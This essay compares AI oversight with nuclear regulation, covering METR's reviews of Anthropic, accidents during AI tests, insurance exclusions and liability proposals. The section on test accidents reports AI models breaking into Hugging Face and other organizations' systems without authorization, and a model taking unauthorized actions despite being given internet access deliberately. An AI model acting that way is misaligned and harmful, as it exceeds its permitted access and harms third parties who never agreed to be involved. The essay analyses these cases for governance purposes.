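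Judging an AI model safe because its capabilities are limited is a little like approving a reactor because it is small. The ACRS found in 1966 that a containment adequate for a small core might not survive the melting of a large one, and a judgment based on limited capabilities will likewise stop applying as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

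METR has been more critical of Anthropic's claims about models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

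METR's access has varied. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or cut their review, though it removed nothing. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that, under the newer arrangement, six METR staff have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details, and in the November assessment of research speed it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal.

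METR can see more than the ACRS could because its staff can use the company's own systems, while the ACRS's members had other jobs and relied largely on papers from the applicant and the AEC's staff. But METR has much less legal power. Congress made the ACRS's reviews compulsory and public in 1957, whereas no law requires Anthropic to give METR access, and no official has to consider what METR finds. Its position is closer to that of Teller's 1947 committee, which advised the agency whose reactors it was judging.

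Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges also considers its staff of about 35 far too small to watch a company of thousands. The objection about size is the weakest, since the ACRS had ten members in 1957, although the AEC's staff did much of their groundwork. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time is much harder to answer.

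### Accidents during tests

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating both models, one of them unreleased, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to an unauthorized message board, which reappeared after it was wiped. The problems it discusses include difficult tasks that left the models without a safe way out and gaps in the safeguards on internal tests.

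Anthropic had four such incidents during hacking tests that an outside partner had built, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The testers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Claude then gained access to other organizations' systems.

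These cases have much in common with the EBR-I meltdown. In each, people were deliberately testing a system near its limits with some of its normal protections off (Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking), and a mistake in the test turned a hazard into an accident. Investigators also learned something about the system itself each time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

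Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the setup error, according to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, but it later retreated from that position. A separate case supports the later view. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

The comparison with test reactors is imperfect. Argonne blew up BORAX-I in the desert, but the AI tests reached companies that had not agreed to take part. The physics of one reactor also applies to others of the same type, while a model's behavior may change every time a developer trains a new one. On the other hand, AI developers usually have a transcript of what the model did, whereas investigators never learned why the SL-1 control rod came out so far.

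Those transcripts still don't give a reliable accident rate, because AI has no agreed unit of exposure like the reactor-year. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It missed a fourth because that set was incomplete. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no more cases as severe, so the rate for all four incidents was one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the added transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to attack anyone.

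More AI incidents are becoming public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. Minarick and Kukielka could identify the near misses at nuclear plants because the plants filed their fault reports with one regulator, but AI companies still largely decide for themselves what to make public. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under a disclosure framework that OpenAI designed.

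As Cotra notes, both companies reported slowing some of their training to work on safety in response to the incidents, though no regulator ordered them to.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Other insurers cover modest losses from AI. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies in 2025 for businesses whose AI tools perform badly.

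Kevin Kalinich, a broker at Aon, told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. The difficulty in 1956 was different, because an accident at one reactor would have left the others running and paying premiums. A flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, so selling more policies would only increase the insurers' total loss.

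Nuclear insurers had neither stable designs nor useful statistics in 1957, but they still sold policies. The blogger aashishreddy sees the lack of an accident record as another obstacle for AI, arguing that AI models change quickly and have never caused a catastrophe, whereas nuclear insurers had stable designs and past incidents to work from. That description fits nuclear insurers today but not those of 1957.

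### Making developers pay

Cristian Trout, whose work Hatz reviewed, proposed in 2024 to copy much of the nuclear liability arrangement. The developer of a frontier model would be solely liable for a catastrophe, without proof of fault and up to a set limit, and would have to carry insurance. That year Gabriel Weil, a law professor, also proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance, but with punitive damages added. If a model did minor harm in a way that might easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but a court would have to decide how close it had come to disaster, which nobody can calculate.

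aashishreddy favors compulsory insurance and shared liability, with the government paying for losses beyond what the industry could bear. Sharing would be difficult with so few companies. Split among the three leading American AI developers, the $15 billion that reactor owners would have to raise after an accident would be $5 billion each.

All these plans require victims to show that a model caused their loss. If someone used a model's advice at one of several steps toward releasing a germ, the developer could argue that the advice made no difference. aashishreddy would require companies to keep the records needed to reconstruct events and would have courts presume causation in some cases. Causation could also be hard to prove after a release from a reactor. The owner of contaminated land could point to the plant, but someone who developed cancer twenty years later usually could not prove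 that the release had caused it.

The argument for outside money begins with the limits of liability. If a catastrophe has a yearly chance *p* and would cost *L*, and the company is worth *W*, then the company's own expected loss is roughly

*p* × min(*L*, *W*)

Suppose *L* is $500 billion, *W* is $50 billion and *p* is 1 in 1,000. Society expects to lose $500 million a year and the company $50 million. aashishreddy concludes that such a company gains nothing from spending more on safety. That is true of measures that only make the disaster smaller, since halving *L* would still leave the company bankrupt. Halving *p*, however, would save the company $25 million a year, though that is a tenth of what society would gain.

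A liability cap below *W* would weaken even that incentive, and critics of the 1957 indemnity raise this moral-hazard objection, but a higher cap would change less because bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. Solomon and colleagues defended the nuclear cap partly by arguing that a serious accident would destroy the utility's own plant, so the utility would still have a reason to prevent one. That argument doesn't carry over to a developer whose model helps a stranger start an epidemic, because the developer would still have its data centers and its weights.
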